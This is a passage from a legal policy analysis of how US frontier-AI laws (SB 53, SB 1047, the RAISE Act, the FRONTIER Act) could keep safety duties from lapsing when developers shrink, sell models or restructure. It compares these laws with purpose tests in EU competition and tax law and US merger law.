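Under SB 53, a developer's place in the large category depends on its group's revenue in the previous calendar year, so one year at $500 million or less can end its duty to publish and follow a safety framework. A version of Germany's six-year rule would keep the developer in that category until its group's revenue had been $500 million or less for six consecutive calendar years.

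Suppose a developer earns $900 million in 2027, then sells its most profitable product and earns $200 million a year from then on. Under the current SB 53, the developer leaves the large category on 1 January 2029. Under the six-year rule, it would leave on 1 January 2034. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2031 alone, the six years would start again and the duties would last until 1 January 2038. The developer would have to document its revenue each year, but nobody would have to find out why it had fallen.

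AI changes a lot in six years. In late 2020 the best-known large language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a three-hundredth of SB 53's threshold. If a six-year rule had applied to a developer that stopped at that point, it would have spent most of the period reviewing a safety framework for a model that newer ones had long surpassed.

For other duties, six years may be too short. Copies of a model can stay in use as long as someone keeps the weights. A developer that moves its training into a joint venture it does not formally control could also wait out the period while the venture builds one frontier model after another.

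The period could instead depend on the duty, as in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a developer to send a yearly compliance statement for as long as the model, or a derivative the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use. The developer would also have had to keep its full safety protocol and test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The wording leaves it unclear whether the statements would have continued if the developer sold the model and the buyer kept it in use.

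The FRONTIER Act's 36-month size test works as a shorter continuation period. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives applies the test afresh on the first day of every month. If a developer spends $100 million a month for three years and then stops, while its revenue stays high enough, its 36-month total falls from $3.6 billion by $100 million a month and drops below the $1 billion threshold after 27 months. A developer that had spent $40 million a month would drop below the threshold after 12 months. Larger developers therefore stay bound for longer, which seems reasonable.

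The text does not specify whether the total still includes spending by a subsidiary the group has since sold. If the total excludes it, the group could end the period at once by selling the subsidiary that did most of the spending.

For transfers within a group, the Social Democrats' bill of 1980, reprinted in *Der Kampf um die Montan-Mitbestimmung*, offers a model with no fixed period. An AI version could provide that a developer that would otherwise lose a duty through a transaction with an affiliate keeps it until no company in the group trains, stores or runs a frontier model. The state would have to prove only that the two companies were affiliates and that a company in the group still trained, stored or ran such a model. Like the German bill, this rule would not cover sales to outsiders or new work that a group starts in a new company.

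### Duties that follow the model

New York briefly had a successor rule, a clause on transferred models in the original RAISE Act. The clause dates from the State Senate's first draft of March 2025, and the March 2026 amendment removed it. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the clause may have been in force for about a week, based on the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

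The clause applied only if the seller gave up all its rights in the model. The buyer then counted as the large developer, however little it had spent on training. The sale contract would normally have been enough to prove the transfer. The motive for the sale did not matter.

A seller could easily have avoided the clause, for example by granting an exclusive licence instead of selling. The seller would then have kept the duties, but the company running the model would have had none.

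A more serious weakness is that the clause applied to affiliates as well as outside buyers. As worded, it would have let a parent transfer a model, along with the duties, to a subsidiary with almost no money. The first draft partly guarded against this with a clause that let courts look through a group's structure. The New York State Senate's final version of the original Act kept the transfer clause but not this safeguard. The state could still have argued that the parent and subsidiary were a "group of persons acting in concert" and therefore a single developer.

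A better successor rule would bind the buyer without fully releasing the seller. The buyer runs the model, so it should protect the weights, follow a safety framework and report incidents. The seller knows how it trained and tested the model, so it should hand over its test records, answer the regulator's questions and pass on any incident it hears of. If the two are affiliates, both should keep all the duties.

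Sellers could object to remaining responsible for a business they had left, and they might get a lower price or call off the sale. Limiting an independent seller's remaining duties to providing information would address most of this objection, because the seller would not be liable for the buyer's decisions and would have had to keep the test records for some time anyway.

SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products or services. For example, a developer could not have made a bank pay the developer's penalties as a condition of using its model. New York's first draft copied this clause too, but the final version of the original Act dropped it.

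### SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities

SB 1047 contained a purpose test for corporate groups. Under section 22606(c)(2), a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, which means that the state can collect the whole amount from any of them. The court had to reach two conclusions first:

- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
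- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

The California Legislature did not specify who had to prove this, but in a civil action the burden would normally fall on the Attorney General as the party bringing the case.

Suppose a parent worth $3 billion trains its models through a subsidiary with assets of $2 million. The subsidiary breaks the law, someone is injured, and a court imposes a penalty of $20 million, which the subsidiary cannot pay. That is the most the bill allowed for a first violation, 10 per cent of the $200 million spent on computing power for the model. If the court finds that the group unreasonably kept the subsidiary short of money to limit liability, the parent owes the penalty too. If the group set up the subsidiary to satisfy a lender and left it short of money for ordinary reasons, the parent probably owes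 nothing under this clause.

Even if California had adopted the clause, it would not have solved the problem that Mannesmann posed. The clause helps the state collect from a group after a violation, but if a restructuring leaves no company with the duty, there is no violation and nothing to collect. Mannesmann's lease took the parent company out of the 1951 Act, and its subsidiary had plenty of assets.

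In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed this clause. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act repeated the clause almost word for word, with "large developer" in place of "developer". Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has an equivalent.

None of the leading federal proposals is known to have a purpose test either. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections of the July FRONTIER Act without mentioning one, and Hashim and colleagues' account of the three current bills mentions none. Short summaries can leave such clauses out, so this is weaker evidence than the text of the state laws.

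### Purpose tests in competition and tax law

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", which are very large online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for a given service. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services to get below these thresholds, and the European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. The article also forbids designated gatekeepers from undermining their duties by contractual, technical or other means, whatever their intent.

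The Commission does not appear to have penalised any company under Article 13 for splitting a service. A similar question came up in 2023, when Apple argued that its Safari browser was really three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to be covered. The Commission treated them as a single service because people used them for the same purpose. Defining the service broadly meant it did not need to use Article 13 or examine Apple's motives.

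In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities of large acquisitions and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. Under 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or other arrangement meant to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

The best-known recent case is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business. After an accounting scandal, Toshiba wanted the money before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for merger reviews. Toshiba sold the voting shares for a token sum to a company created for the deal, while Canon paid about $6.1 billion for other rights, including an option to acquire those shares. The US Justice Department alleged that the deal was structured this way to avoid notifying the authorities. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each to settle the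 case.

Toshiba's need for cash explained why the companies were in a hurry, but it was not an independent reason for putting the voting shares in a company that had no other business. The penalty came three years later and was less than a tenth of one per cent of the price, so it may not deter another company under the same pressure.

EU tax law has a more detailed test. Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 requires national authorities to ignore an arrangement when calculating corporate tax if it meets two conditions. One of its main purposes must be to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement must not be genuine, meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

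The leading judgments rest on older rules and on a general principle of EU law against abuse. In February 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on several Danish cases in which companies had paid dividends or interest through companies in other EU countries, reducing the tax due in Denmark. The court held that a tax authority must refuse the tax advantage if there is abuse, even without a national law against it, but that the authority must establish the abuse. One case concerned dividends that a Danish subsidiary of the American company NetApp had paid in 2005 and 2006. In the final ruling in January 2023, Denmark's Supreme Court upheld the tax on one dividend but not on the other.

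| Test | What sets it off | Motive required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, section 22606(c)(2) (vetoed) | A violation whose penalty or remedy the group's structure would frustrate | Purposely and unreasonably limiting or avoiding liability | Affiliates share the liability |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | A company splits a service to stay below the thresholds | Escaping the thresholds | The Commission can designate the company anyway |
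| 16 CFR 801.90 | Companies arrange a deal so that they need not notify it | Avoiding notification | The authorities judge the deal by its substance |
| Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, Article 6 | An arrangement without valid commercial reasons produces a tax advantage | A tax advantage as one of the main purposes | The authorities tax the company as if the arrangement did not exist |

An AI law could borrow more from the competition and tax rules than from SB 1047, because those rules restore the original duty. For example, if one of the main purposes of a transfer was to avoid a duty under the law, a court could disregard the transfer and treat the original company as still carrying on the activity. The EU's AI Act has no specific rule of this kind. It covers some foreign providers of AI systems whose output is meant for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention according to a recital, but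 this rule applies whatever the provider's motive.

### Mixed motives, caution and delay

A purpose test is hardest to apply when a company also has a good business reason. If a test had required avoidance to be the only purpose of Mannesmann's lease, the expected savings would have been a complete defence. If avoidance only had to be one of the main purposes, a court could have compared the lease with a realistic alternative, the union's operating contract. It would then have had to decide whether the extra 15 million marks a year the lease would save explained the choice.

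This comparison makes the inquiry easier because it relies on figures and rejected options rather than on anyone's private thoughts, but it still requires judgement. Managers may honestly believe that a slightly cheaper and simpler structure is worth having, and two judges could disagree about how much 15 million marks matters. Germany's ban on misusing European Companies has left lawyers similarly uncertain.

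A vague test may also deter reorganisations that have nothing to do with avoidance. A developer that wants to finance a data centre through a joint venture might hesitate if a court could later call the venture a device for avoiding the rules. The seriousness of this problem depends on what follows from such a ruling. If the developer merely keeps its old reporting duties, an honest company loses very little, because the venture can still own the buildings, borrow money and share the profits. SB 1047's clause could have made a company pay for an affiliate's violation, which helps to justify its stricter wording.

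Regulators can reduce the uncertainty further by answering questions in advance. American merger officials already give companies informal advice on whether a deal needs notification. An AI regulator could do the same without a large staff, because there are so few frontier developers. A company that described its plan fully and got a favourable answer should be able to rely on that answer.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for tax. A tax authority can collect the money with interest years later, but a safety report on a model is of little use once the developer has withdrawn it, and an incident report that arrives three years late cannot help anyone respond. A purpose test therefore works better as a supplement to a continuation rule, which keeps the duties in force during the legal dispute.

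A regulator could also have the power to keep the duties in force temporarily. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provides for much stronger temporary orders. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. An order that only required a company to keep filing its reports during a dispute would interfere far less, so it could reasonably need less evidence.

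### Finding out in time

The table shows how far the two state laws and the July FRONTIER Act provide for these remedies and for early warning. "None mentioned" means the sponsors' summary of the bill lists no such provision.

| Tool | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-tier duties continue after a drop in size | None | None | For part of the 36-month period |
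| Duties pass to the buyer of a model | None | None since the amendment | None mentioned |
| Purpose test | None | None | None mentioned |
| Notice of a model's transfer | None | When ownership changes | By the date of the transfer |
| Regular ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Safety staff | None | None mentioned |
| Officials can change the thresholds | They can only recommend | They can only recommend | They can only raise them |

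Neither notice rule requires warning before the day of the transfer. By then the buyer may already have the weights, and a copy is hard to take back. A rule requiring 30 days' notice would give the regulator time to ask which company will run the model, who will employ the safety staff and whether any duty will lapse. OpenAI accepted a similar condition in its agreement with California, which requires 21 days' notice of certain changes.

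A notice rule for transfers would still miss a group that leaves its old model in place and trains the next one in a new company. To cover this case, the rule would also have to require the group to give notice before any affiliate, or any joint venture it supplies with computing power, began a training run above the threshold.

The disclosure statement in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* identifies the developer's owners, but not its subsidiaries and sister companies, or which of them stores the weights or employs the safety team.

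New York could probably fix this without a new law. The Act authorises the responsible office to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could require a yearly chart of the corporate group and perhaps advance notice of transfers. It could not easily extend its rules to a parent company that has trained no model, because the Act itself defines "frontier developer".

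A yearly certification could be based on SB 1047's compliance statement. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the statement and describe how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. The statement dealt with safety, but a law could add a section on corporate structure. The officer would list which affiliate trained, stored, ran and sold each model, note any changes since the previous year and state whether a change had ended any duty. The officer's signature would make it harder for the group to claim later that nobody knew about a change.

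The penalty for not filing also has to be large enough to deter developers. New York's $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, and the July FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day to $3.65 million. Even the larger amount is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI. But a developer without a current statement would also be barred from developing or operating frontier models, and a court order enforcing that ban would cost it far more than the daily penalty.

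A regulator should not have to rely on the group's own account. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The state could have compared these records with the developers' statements. If a little-known company rented enough chips for a frontier model, the payment records might have linked it to a larger group.

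Auditors are another independent source. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that a law Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2027, and that neither California nor New York requires this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate in the same words as SB 53. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who returns every year may notice that a safety team or a set of weights has moved to another company, if the auditor can also examine affiliates.

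Employees may know of a planned restructuring before outsiders do, but the people planning it are mostly lawyers and finance staff. SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises it, protects only safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, and a lawful restructuring may be neither. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks, but it too covered only reports of violations or unreasonable risks. A law with a purpose test should therefore state that it protects reports of plans to avoid it.

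If officials can adjust a threshold, they can respond when several companies settle just below it. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill of that name, describes proposed amendments that would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. SB 53 leaves such changes to the legislature, while New York's office can recommend them in its yearly reports from 2028.

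Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill allows only increases, but officials would have to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold.

The argument against giving officials more freedom is that elected lawmakers should decide whom a law binds, and that developers need to know before a training run whether the law will apply to it. A legislature could meet both concerns by limiting officials to a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and exempting training runs already under way from any change.
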